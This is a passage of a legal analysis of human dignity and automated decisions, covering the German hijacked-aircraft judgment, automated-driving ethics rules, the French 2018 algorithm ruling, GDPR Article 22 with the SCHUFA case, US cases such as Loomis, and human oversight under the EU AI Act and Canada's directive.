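The Court also answered the main arguments for shooting down the aircraft. It called the claim that people who board an aircraft accept this risk an "entirely preposterous fiction". Another argument was that the passengers would die anyway. The Court replied that the constitution protects a life equally however little of it is left, and that people on the ground usually cannot be sure the passengers are lost. It rejected most sharply the idea that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because this treats people as parts of a thing. Finally, the Court held that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground but may use only constitutional means to do so.

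The ruling concerns only operations outside war. The Court left open whether citizens might have to give their lives if an attack threatened the existence of the state, and it did not decide whether a minister or pilot who shot down an airliner anyway would be guilty of a crime.

### Why attackers are different

If only the attackers are on board, dignity does not prevent the air force from shooting down the plane. The Court reasoned that the state then treats them as subjects, because it holds them responsible for a plan they chose and could abandon at any moment. The people on board can also remove much of the uncertainty, since a pilot with no hostile plan can turn away or land.

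The Court then did weigh the attackers' lives, asking whether shooting down the aircraft would serve a legitimate aim, could achieve it, was necessary, and was proportionate to their deaths. It answered yes to each, although commanders would also have to consider people whom the debris might hit. It saw no difficulty with shooting down an unmanned aircraft. The dignity ruling therefore protects people who have done nothing to cause the danger, and leaves the ordinary weighing of interests in place for those who have.

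### The commission on automated driving

In 2016 the transport minister appointed a commission, chaired by former Constitutional Court judge Udo Di Fabio, to write ethical rules for automated cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules, which are not legally binding. Under these rules, cars should avoid dangerous situations. If harm is unavoidable, they must damage property or injure animals rather than injure people. They must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

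The commission offered no fixed rule for a true dilemma, in which the car can save one life only by taking another. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later find that he was not to blame, because he was terrified and had only a second to react. In its 2006 judgment, the Constitutional Court could refuse to authorise shooting down a hijacked aircraft and still leave room to excuse a person who did it. That is harder with a self-driving car, because a programmer writes its instructions months in advance, without the pressure of an emergency.

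The commission refused to offset one person's life against another's, but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk even though it harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. When several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many the car can save, hitting as few as possible seemed reasonable, but the members could not fully agree and asked for more research.

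### What section 1e requires

In 2021 parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The amendment took effect on 28 July, according to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*. Section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm, which must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Bundestag, the lower house, voted in March 2026 to amend the Act again (*Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026), so the points below concern the 2021 wording.

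The German government explained its reasons in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It said that any rule for dilemmas has to respect dignity and the right to life, and it preferred a general rule because a list of particular dilemmas would always have gaps. It repeated the commission's ban on weighing people by age, sex or condition, but did not mention how many people a car might hit when explaining this rule.

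In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) say the Act leaves open whether offsetting lives is forbidden. They think it plausible that the Act forbids it, given the views of the commission and the Constitutional Court, but they want the state to say so clearly. They also ask whether breaking a traffic rule counts as a personal characteristic. If it doesn't, a car might be allowed to hit a jaywalker rather than someone crossing lawfully.

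### One person or three

Suppose a driverless shuttle's brakes fail as it approaches three pedestrians. It can keep going and hit all three, or swerve and hit one person standing on the pavement. In a second version, the shuttle is already skidding towards all four, and its computer can still steer it into either the one or the three. In both versions, anyone it hits will die.

| Text | Swerving into the bystander to save three | Skidding towards all four and choosing the path that hits one | Choosing by age |
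|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 judgment | Counts strongly against a statute that orders it; does not decide what a company may program | Not decided, though the Court rejected the similar argument that the passengers were doomed anyway | Incompatible with the equal value of every life |
| 2017 commission | Forbidden as a trade of one life for others, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Perhaps allowed; no consensus | Forbidden |
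| Section 1e (2021) | Not settled | Not settled, though the duty to reduce harm favours hitting one | Forbidden |

The commission gives a clearer answer if the three people are passengers in the shuttle. Those who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't, so the shuttle may not save its passengers by driving into the person on the pavement.

The vaccination argument can be tested on the first version. If each of the four pedestrians was equally likely to be the one standing apart, each had a 75% chance of dying if the shuttle kept going and a 25% chance if it swerved, so before the accident all four would have had reason to prefer a shuttle that swerves. But the commission requires programming to reduce the risk to every road user equally. A night cleaner who always walks to work alone might be the single pedestrian in nine out of ten such accidents. A shuttle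 that swerves would raise her risk of dying in one from 10% to 90%.

The argument also applies to the airliner better than the commission acknowledged. The commission distinguished the two cases because a programmer doesn't know who the victims will be, but Parliament didn't know either when it passed the Aviation Security Act. A law that saved more people than it killed could also have lowered the average citizen's risk. The Court still declared the Act unconstitutional. A defender of the distinction can reply that a minister would have applied the Act to a particular group of passengers, but a car also applies its program to particular pedestrians.

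A manufacturer could avoid part of the problem by programming the car to brake as hard as possible and stay in its lane, because nobody would then have instructed it to hit the bystander. But a company that knows the car could have saved two more lives has also made a choice, and section 1e requires the system to reduce harm.

The two legal texts also bind different parties. The judgment binds the state, including parliament when it writes rules for cars, and nothing can outweigh the passengers' dignity. Section 1e applies to the manufacturer, who needs an operating permit and must declare that the vehicle meets the requirements. It is an ordinary statute, which a simple majority can change as long as the new version is constitutional. If the statute has no rule on whether a car may take the number of people at risk into account, companies will have to decide that themselves.

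### Calculation, sacrifice and the missing human

People who apply the judgment to machines often assume that a computer makes a person an object by deciding about their life. This could be true because the computer treats people as quantities in a calculation, because it sacrifices someone, or because no human makes the decision.

Counting people does not by itself treat them as mere objects, though Dürig's phrase about an interchangeable quantity might suggest that it does. Hospitals count patients when they plan beds, and the Constitutional Court itself weighed lives when only attackers were on board. The judgment prevents the state from justifying the killing of innocent people on the ground that it would save more lives.

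The judgment most directly supports sacrifice as the reason. The Court objected that the state would deliberately kill people who had not caused the danger and could not escape, in order to save others. Part of this reasoning is open to challenge, because the passengers' deaths would not help anyone. Shooting down an empty aircraft would save the people on the ground just as well, so the passengers' deaths would strictly be a known side effect of destroying the aircraft. The bystander's death is similar, because the three pedestrians survive if the shuttle swerves, whether or not anyone is standing on the pavement.

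This challenge does not defeat the Court's broader point that the state would be disposing of the lives of people it also has a duty to protect. But that point needs a limit, because governments build new motorways knowing that the roads will kill some innocent people. The most plausible limit is to apply it only to acts aimed at particular people, such as firing a missile, and not to building a motorway. Programming a car to swerve lies somewhere between the two.

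The judgment gives little support to the claim that a decision violates dignity because no human made it. The Aviation Security Act required a minister to give the order personally, and the Court still found a violation. If a computer gave the order instead, the passengers would die for the same reason, and the Court's argument would apply unchanged. If the computer held fire because innocent people were on board, no human would have made the decision, but nobody would have been treated as a mere object.

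The best argument for requiring a human to decide comes from the Court's remarks about uncertainty. The situation on board can change within seconds, and passengers may act in ways that make shooting the plane down unnecessary. A program written long before might miss such changes. But so might a minister who depends on confused reports, and a machine with better information could make fewer mistakes.

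The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving came closer to objecting to machine decisions as such. It imagined a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff to save them, but in an automated car the program makes that choice for him. The commission worried that people would lose moral self-determination in matters of life and death. This is a serious objection on behalf of the driver, whose life is at stake, but it doesn't show that the children are treated worse because a program decided.

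Under the 2021 amendment, no human decides at the critical moment. A natural person, called the technical supervisor, must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve unusual manoeuvres. The German government explained that the supervisor need not watch constantly and may be responsible for several vehicles. The vehicle must handle sudden events itself, and it must not carry out a manoeuvre the supervisor orders if this would endanger people. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, asks parliament in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) to let a company act as supervisor too. The government ruled this out in 2021 because a company's internal organisation might interfere with the supervisor's duties.

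Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a machine's decision violates dignity in itself. That argument therefore needs a reason that the 2006 judgment does not supply.

### The objections

Critics say that the object formula is too vague to decide cases. The Constitutional Court partly conceded this in a 1970 judgment on telephone surveillance, saying that the formula can only indicate a direction, because the law often makes people comply regardless of their interests. A taxpayer, for example, has little say in his tax bill, but few people would say that taxing him violates his dignity. The 2006 judgment likewise makes whether someone is treated as a mere object depend on the situation. Defenders can reply that the formula is meant for extreme cases such as torture, where it works well. It helps less with a car that swerves, as the commission's disagreement shows.

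A more serious objection is that refusing to count lives leads to more deaths. Suppose 300 people are on board and 3,000 more will die if the aircraft hits its target. Shooting it down kills 300. If the hijackers succeed with probability p, not shooting leads to an average of 3,300 × p deaths, so shooting saves lives on average whenever p is above about 9%. With only 50 people at the target, p would have to be above about 86%. The uncertainty the Court stressed is therefore a good reason not to shoot when few people are at the target, but a weak one when many are, and in that case the ruling has to rest on principle.

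The state may not sacrifice innocent people just because doing so would save more lives. This rule gives everyone some security, including people who will never board a hijacked aircraft, but it could also lead to more deaths. Many people find that unacceptable. In Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, an air force pilot shoots down an airliner with 164 people on board to save 70,000 in a stadium, and the audience decides whether he is guilty of murder. When German television broadcast a film of it in 2016, about 87% of the viewers who voted acquitted him. Their verdict is compatible with the Court's ruling, which held that a statute could not authorise such a killing but left open whether a pilot who carried one out would be criminally guilty.

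Other constitutions allow courts to weigh dignity against other interests. Israel's Basic Law on human dignity lets a statute limit the rights protected by the Basic Law if the statute's purpose is proper and the limit goes no further than necessary. South Africa's general limitation clause also covers dignity. Balancing can still give strong protection. In 1995, South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty after weighing the state's reasons for it.

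German jurists have also disagreed about balancing. In 2003 Matthias Herdegen, who rewrote Dürig's commentary on Article 1, argued that judges may weigh circumstances when they decide whether a treatment violates dignity at all. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a former constitutional judge, protested that this gave up the promise the drafters had made after Nazi rule. He feared that if a good enough reason could override the right, a government would override it when it felt most threatened.

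A court that weighs dignity against other interests could uphold a statute requiring driverless cars to hit one person rather than three if the statute saved enough lives. A German court would first have to decide whether the statute treats the one person as a mere object. If it does, no number of lives saved could justify it.

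## Decisions by machine alone: the French ruling of 2018 and the SCHUFA judgment

The French Constitutional Council, which can review statutes before they take effect, had to decide in 2018 whether the state may leave a decision to a machine. The German court did not have to decide this in its 2006 ruling on hijacked aircraft, because a minister would have given the order. The French parliament had allowed authorities to make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone in more cases, and a group of senators objected. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June, the Council accepted such decisions under conditions, one of which concerns algorithms that change their own rules.

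### What the Council allowed and what it barred

The senators argued that an authority that relies only on an algorithm gives up its power to assess individual situations. They worried most about self-learning algorithms. If an algorithm can revise the rules it applies, officials may not know which rules produced a decision, and those rules work like unpublished regulations.

The senators relied on Article 16 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which requires a society to guarantee rights, and on Article 21 of the Constitution, which gives the prime minister the power to make regulations. They did not invoke dignity against automated decisions. The Council has treated dignity as a constitutional principle since 1994, but did not mention it in its answer.

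The Council rejected the argument about regulations because the statute only lets an authority apply rules and criteria defined in advance by the controller, the body responsible for the data processing. An authority still needs a legal basis for each decision and may apply only the law in force.

The Council relied on several safeguards in assessing the guarantee of rights. The authority must state in its decision that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If the explanation would reveal a legally protected secret, the authority may not decide by algorithm alone. The person can appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. A judge can order the authority to disclose how the algorithm works. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

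The controller must also have enough command of the algorithm and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. The Council therefore concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation.

This ban is narrow. An authority may still use a program that learned from past cases, provided the program stays fixed while in use. It may also let a self-revising program advise an official who then decides. The ruling binds only public authorities when they decide about individuals, so an AI company whose models help build their successors cannot breach it. But the ruling makes the legality of a decision depend on whether somebody can follow the changes in a machine, which few constitutional courts have required.

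Lanna, in *France* (2026), notes that no French statute defines an automated administrative decision. The duty to be transparent is broader than the ban. As the French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), explains, the duty applies whenever an authority uses an algorithm to make an individual decision or to help make one.

The Council returned to such partial use in a case about university admissions (*Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020). A students' union objected to a rule that let universities keep their sorting algorithms secret. The Council upheld the rule on condition that each university publish its criteria after the admissions round and report how far it used algorithms.

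### A benefits system that retrains itself each night

Suppose a housing-benefit office lets a program decide 100,000 claims without human involvement. The program retrains each night on the day's cases, so by morning it applies slightly different rules. The Council did not define validation, but its reasoning rules out some forms of it.

It is hardly enough for the office to approve the learning method once, when it buys the system, because the Council required the controller to define the criteria in advance. The office would know how the program learns, but not which rules it was applying on a given day.

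The office could instead have an official check the program's accuracy every morning. Suppose the old and new versions both decide 98% of claims correctly. Among 2,000 lone parents with irregular earnings, however, wrong decisions have risen from 40 to 400, or from one in fifty to one in five, while errors among everyone else have fallen from 1,960 to 1,600. An official who approves the new version because the overall figure is still 98% would miss the rise in errors among lone parents.

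A better check would keep the new version out of use until someone has run both versions on the same claims and examined the decisions that differ. If the new version refuses people because they moved house twice in a year, and moving house is irrelevant under the statute, the official has to reject that version. The office must also keep a copy of every version it uses, because a claimant refused on 3 March can ask how the program worked that day. This would probably satisfy the Council, since someone would have examined the new rules before they affected anybody.

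It would also take a lot of time. If the two versions disagree on 1% of the claims, the office has 1,000 differences to examine, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each. The office cannot do that every night without a large night shift, but it could let the program retrain nightly and release a new version four times a year. Under this condition, therefore, the rules can change only as fast as the office can examine the changes.

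The Council left open whether the office could use another program for the validation, since it required validation by the controller, which is an authority rather than a particular person. But an office that knew only that a second program had approved the first one's result could not give a claimant a detailed explanation, so somebody in the office would still need to understand that result.

### From the French Act of 1978 to Article 22

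The idea that a machine should not decide alone is much older than today's AI. France's data protection act of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis of a decision. The European Community adopted a version of this rule in a 1995 directive, and the EU replaced it with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

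Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

A solely automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. Controllers may use sensitive data in such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and safeguards are required in both cases.

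The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22(1) contains a prohibition in principle, which applies without anyone having to invoke it, even though the article is worded as a "right". This matters because people often do not know that a program decided their case. Article 22 binds companies as well as the state, which makes it much wider than the French ruling. Its exceptions are also wide, especially consent, since somebody who needs a loan will usually agree to it.

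### A credit score as a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after the German company that calculated the score. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. SCHUFA groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to predict how likely the person is to repay a loan.

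A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. After the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether a score can itself be an automated decision.

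The CJEU tested the score against the three conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that the processing was automated. The score also affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low. So the agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender draws strongly.

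The Court's best reason was that OQ would otherwise have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would know how the score was calculated but would not have to explain it, because it had decided nothing. The lender might have to explain the score but would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

One difficulty is that an agency's duties now depend on how its customers use its scores. SCHUFA might send the same score to two banks, one of which follows it strictly while the other treats it as one fact among many. The score would be a decision at the first bank and probably not at the second. An agency can reduce this uncertainty by setting terms for its customers, but it would still have to find out whether they followed those terms.

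Because the score was a decision, SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring was sufficient, because it regulates the use of a score and not its calculation. The CJEU left that point to the German court, but specified that a national law permitting such scores must require sound statistical methods, measures against error and discrimination, and at least the right to obtain human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision. The CJEU reasoned from the risks that automated processing poses to people's rights and did not rely on dignity.

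A dispute in France raises a similar question about investigations. The National Family Allowance Fund scores benefit recipients, and those with high scores are more likely to be checked. In a court filing published by Amnesty International (2024), the fund's challengers argue that the scoring amounts to automated decision-making, breaches Article 22 and discriminates indirectly. The fund can answer that an inspector decides whether anybody loses money. The strength of that answer depends on whether the investigation itself is serious enough to count under Article 22, and an inspection of a poor family's bank account and home life plausibly is.

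### What a refused customer can find out

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how the assessment was made, and the case reached the CJEU as C-203/22.

In February 2025 the Court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and handing over a complex formula does not do that. Telling her how far the result would have changed with different data may be enough.

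If CK learns from such an explanation that she would have passed with one fewer change of address, she can check whether the recorded addresses are right and argue that moving house is a poor reason to refuse her a phone. But a single comparison may mislead her if several factors worked together, and she cannot easily check whether the company chose the most informative comparison.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. The French ruling of 2018 is stricter, since an authority that cannot explain its algorithm because of a protected secret must stop deciding by algorithm alone, whereas Dun & Bradstreet could keep its algorithm and some of its secrets.

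### One loan application

Marta wants to borrow 8,000 euros for a car. Her credit score is low, partly because of an unpaid phone bill that she disputes. She applies on a bank's website, which refuses her within seconds because her score is below the bank's minimum.

Article 22 clearly applies, since no human took part and the refusal seriously affects Marta. The bank needs an exception and would probably claim that an automatic decision was necessary for the contract. This is debatable because banks made loans for centuries without computers. If the exception applies, Marta can ask for a person to intervene, tell that person about the phone bill and contest the refusal.

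To avoid Article 22, the bank might have an employee sign each refusal. Article 22 should still apply if he sees only Marta's name, the sum and the score, signs two hundred refusals a day and has no power to lend to anyone below the limit. Guidance from the European data protection authorities requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

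*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a 2023 case in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. The drivers challenged this, and the court found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. In Marta's case, even if a court treated the bank employee as the decision-maker, she could still turn to the credit agency, because under the SCHUFA judgment the score is itself a decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

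The employee's signature does take the refusal outside Article 22 if he really makes the decision. He might read Marta's payslips and her letter about the phone bill, be free to lend to her despite the score, and refuse because her rent already takes half her income. The bank has then not left the decision to a machine alone, and the score did not determine the result, so the agency has probably made no automated decision either.

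The proportion of low-scoring applicants whom a bank refuses can mislead a court about whether the bank relies blindly on the score. Suppose the bank refuses 980 of 1,000 such applicants. Of the 1,000, 960 might have had such weak finances that a careful lender would have refused them without any score. If the employee lent to 20 of the other 40, he disagreed with the score in half the cases where there was a reason to. A court should look at those 40 to determine whether the score was decisive.

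Oddly, once a person has properly considered her application, Marta loses her rights under Article 22 to contest the refusal and to obtain an explanation of how the decision was made. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, closes much of this gap. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing at all, the customer can ask for an explanation, give her view and request a review. For loans, it now matters less whether the machine decided alone, but it still matters for a job, a flat or an insurance policy.

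### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. The new text would list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. It would also allow an automated decision for a contract even if a human could have made it. The bank could then refuse Marta automatically without showing that its employees could not have made the decision.

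European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). Supporters can reply that the safeguards would remain and that companies need to know when automation is lawful. This argument has some force because the meaning of "necessary" is currently unclear. But a clearer rule could also have specified when a bank must involve a person.

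Member states appear to have dropped the amendments to Article 22 early on. Their first draft on this part, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* of 20 February 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), no longer seems to contain them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

On 21 October the member states agreed their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, Council of the EU, 2026). Neither The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* nor the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) lists a change to Article 22 among the position's main points. The firm wrote on 24 November that talks could begin once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. The campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy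 for its *Ranking* of the Parliament's members, so the text may still change a lot.

As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its 2018 wording. The Commission's version is unlikely to become law unless Parliament supports it and persuades the member states to restore it.

Other parts of the package could weaken Article 22 without changing its text. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. They applied the Commission's proposal to four past cases about data abuse at work. In one, Uber drivers had used their right of access to find out how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them. They conclude that employers could more easily refuse such requests, for instance by arguing that a worker only wants evidence for a lawsuit. A driver who cannot find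 out that a program dismissed him will have trouble contesting the dismissal.

### How American courts treat the same problem

In 2013 the police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Loomis scored high on every measure, and the judge mentioned this when he sentenced him to prison.

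Loomis appealed because the company kept its formula secret, so he could not check whether his scores were right. He also objected that the scores relied on data about groups and took his sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal. Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into the scores, and the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

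The Court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from making them the determining factor in the sentence. It also required the report to warn the judge about the program's weaknesses, including that its weighting is secret, that it uses group data and that studies suggest it classifies too many minority offenders as high risk. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

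*Loomis* and the SCHUFA judgment both concern a score that one party calculates and another uses. The Court of Justice treated the score's influence as a reason to give the person additional rights, whereas the Wisconsin Supreme Court treated the judge's ability to disagree with the score as a reason to refuse them. The Wisconsin limit is hard to enforce, because a judge can always say, perhaps sincerely, that he would have reached the same result without the score.

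Later American cases have gone further in protecting people who could not check a computer's results. In 2017 a federal judge allowed Houston teachers to pursue a due process claim over secret performance scores that could get them dismissed. The school district could not verify the scores either. The judge thought the company that produced them could keep its formula secret, but the district might then have to stop using the scores for dismissals. This resembles the French rule that an authority must not decide solely by an algorithm it cannot explain.

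The clearest example of harm is from Michigan, where a state computer system accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud from 2013 to 2015, and the state seized wages and tax refunds. When officials reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human involvement, they found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the victims to seek damages for a violation of due process under the state constitution. In 2024, a federal judge held that Tennessee had violated the due process rights of people who lost health coverage because of its eligibility system.

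These complaints were about notice and the chance to object, so they would have been just as valid if an official had made the decisions. The table applies the report's three questions to each approach.

| | Whom it binds | What it forbids | What can outweigh or lift the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| French decision of 2018 | Public authorities | Deciding by algorithm alone without meeting the conditions, including validation of rules that the algorithm has revised | Nothing in the individual case; if the authority cannot meet the conditions, an official must take part in the decision |
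| GDPR, Article 22 | Companies and public authorities | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Necessity for a contract, a law with safeguards, or explicit consent |
| *State v. Loomis* | Sentencing judges in Wisconsin | Letting a risk score determine the sentence | No stated exception, but a judge may still give the score some weight |
| US due process in benefit cases | Federal, state and local government | Taking a benefit or property without notice and a real chance to object | The cost to the government, weighed against the person's interest and the risk of error |

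### Whether people need a right to a human decision

The Italian constitutional lawyer Andrea Simoncini argues in *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* (2019) that exclusive reliance on algorithms is unconstitutional. Constitutions exist to limit power, and he thinks technology becomes a form of power once it makes decisions that people used to make. He therefore wants a principle of non-exclusivity, under which no machine may make a serious decision about a person alone. He also wants algorithmic decisions to be understandable and non-discriminatory.

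Simoncini considers Article 22 too weak to secure this because its exceptions cover many of the most common decisions. He also argues that a program has a practical force that the law does not give it. An official who follows the program has little to explain, while one who departs from it has to justify himself if something goes wrong. The program can therefore determine the decision even when its output is only advice.

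In December 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, adopted the principle of non-exclusivity, which requires a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or rejecting an automatic decision. Teachers had sued because the education ministry's software had assigned some of them to posts far from home in ways nobody could explain.

Simoncini's argument is most persuasive for decisions by the state, because citizens should be able to hold somebody responsible for the use of public power. But his point about practical force also counts against his remedy, because if officials tend to follow the program, adding an official may change little except who signs the decision. To restore human judgement, the law would need to give that official enough time and freedom to disagree, or keep the program out of the decision.

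The American legal scholar Aziz Huq reaches the opposite conclusion in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examines four possible reasons for such a right and finds that none justifies it in general. A good program may make fewer mistakes than people do, so accuracy does not justify the right. Nor does the wish to participate and hear reasons, since officials decide many cases without a hearing and a machine process can let people submit facts. Some people object that programs judge them as members of a group, but human officials also generalise, often without noticing. Finally, machine decisions may harm third parties, but Huq thinks the law can deal with such harms without requiring a human to decide.

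Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would have to meet standards of due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a score is well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that about 20 in every 100 people with a predicted 20% risk of default do default. Calibration in this sense is not enough to protect anyone. If 5% of all borrowers default, a program that gives every borrower a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Huq's right therefore depends on the other standards, and on somebody who can test whether the program meets them.

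Some invented figures show how strong his point about accuracy is. Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to a benefit. Officials would wrongly refuse 12% of them, or 1,200 people, and a program would wrongly refuse 8%, or 800. If everyone has a right to a first decision by an official, 400 more people go without the benefit. If instead the program decides first, 300 of the 800 ask an official to review the refusal, and officials correct 88% of those cases, then 264 people get the benefit after all and the number of wrong refusals falls to 536.

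On these figures, the program with a human appeal does better than either alone. The gain would be smaller if the program's mistakes were mostly in cases that officials also find hard. It would also mainly benefit people with the time and confidence to appeal, so an authority that cares about the other 500 would have to look for the program's errors itself.

Huq's argument is therefore strong against a right to have a human decide first, but much weaker against a right to have a human review a machine's decision afterwards, which is mostly what Article 22 and the French conditions provide. Both would have helped the people in Michigan. So would the right Huq proposes, because a system that was wrong in 93% of the cases officials reviewed fails any reasonable standard.

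The harder case is a correct and well-explained decision that a person still resents because a machine made it. Few people would mind if a computer calculated their tax refund, but many would mind if one decided to take away their child, even if its record were slightly better than a judge's. They might want somebody who can see that the rule was never meant for a family like theirs. Huq can reply that a judge who is free to make such exceptions is also free to favour families who resemble his own.

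They might also think that a person who takes away a child should have to face the parents. Better software could meet most of the demands in the French and European rulings, but it cannot meet this one. Those rulings protect people's ability to understand and challenge a decision, so the case for having a human decide first weakens as machines get better at explaining what they did. Anyone who wants a lasting right to a human decision will have to show that leaving the decision to a machine wrongs the parents even when the decision is correct.

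## The European duty of human oversight, and whether overseers can do the job

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also puts duties on the companies that make and use AI systems. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee certain systems effectively while those systems are running. Oversight helps only if the overseers notice when a system goes wrong and can do something about it. Experiments give reason to doubt that they usually will.

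### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, assessing credit and policing. Annex I covers products such as lifts and medical devices, in which a fault in the AI could injure someone. The Act excludes military systems and systems built solely for scientific research. AI agents that help their maker design its next model will therefore usually fall outside Article 14, although losing human control of these agents could do the most damage.

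The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what an overseer must be able to do. Take a recruiter who oversees a program that ranks job applicants. The program's maker, called the provider, must enable her to understand its limits, such as poor handling of foreign qualifications, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a program's output. She must also be able to monitor the program for anomalies, interpret its scores correctly, disregard or reverse a ranking, and stop the program safely. Her employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

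The recruiter doesn't have to approve every ranking. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting of use, and the list of abilities applies "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 binds companies as well as public authorities, but it doesn't forbid any particular decision. How much protection it gives depends from the start on a judgement about what is proportionate.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred. But the same lookalike will often fool both people, so the real gain is smaller. National or EU lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control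 and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of such software, so this exception could remove much of the protection.

The duty of human oversight in *Article 14* does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amendment postponed it a few days beforehand. It will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028.

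### Canada's human final decision

Canada's federal government has a stricter rule for its own decisions. Under the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must rate a system's impact from level I to level IV before using it. The rating comes from a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. In the directive's 2024 wording, a system at level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. A human must make the final decision at level III, where the effects can be hard to reverse, and at level IV, where they are often irreversible.

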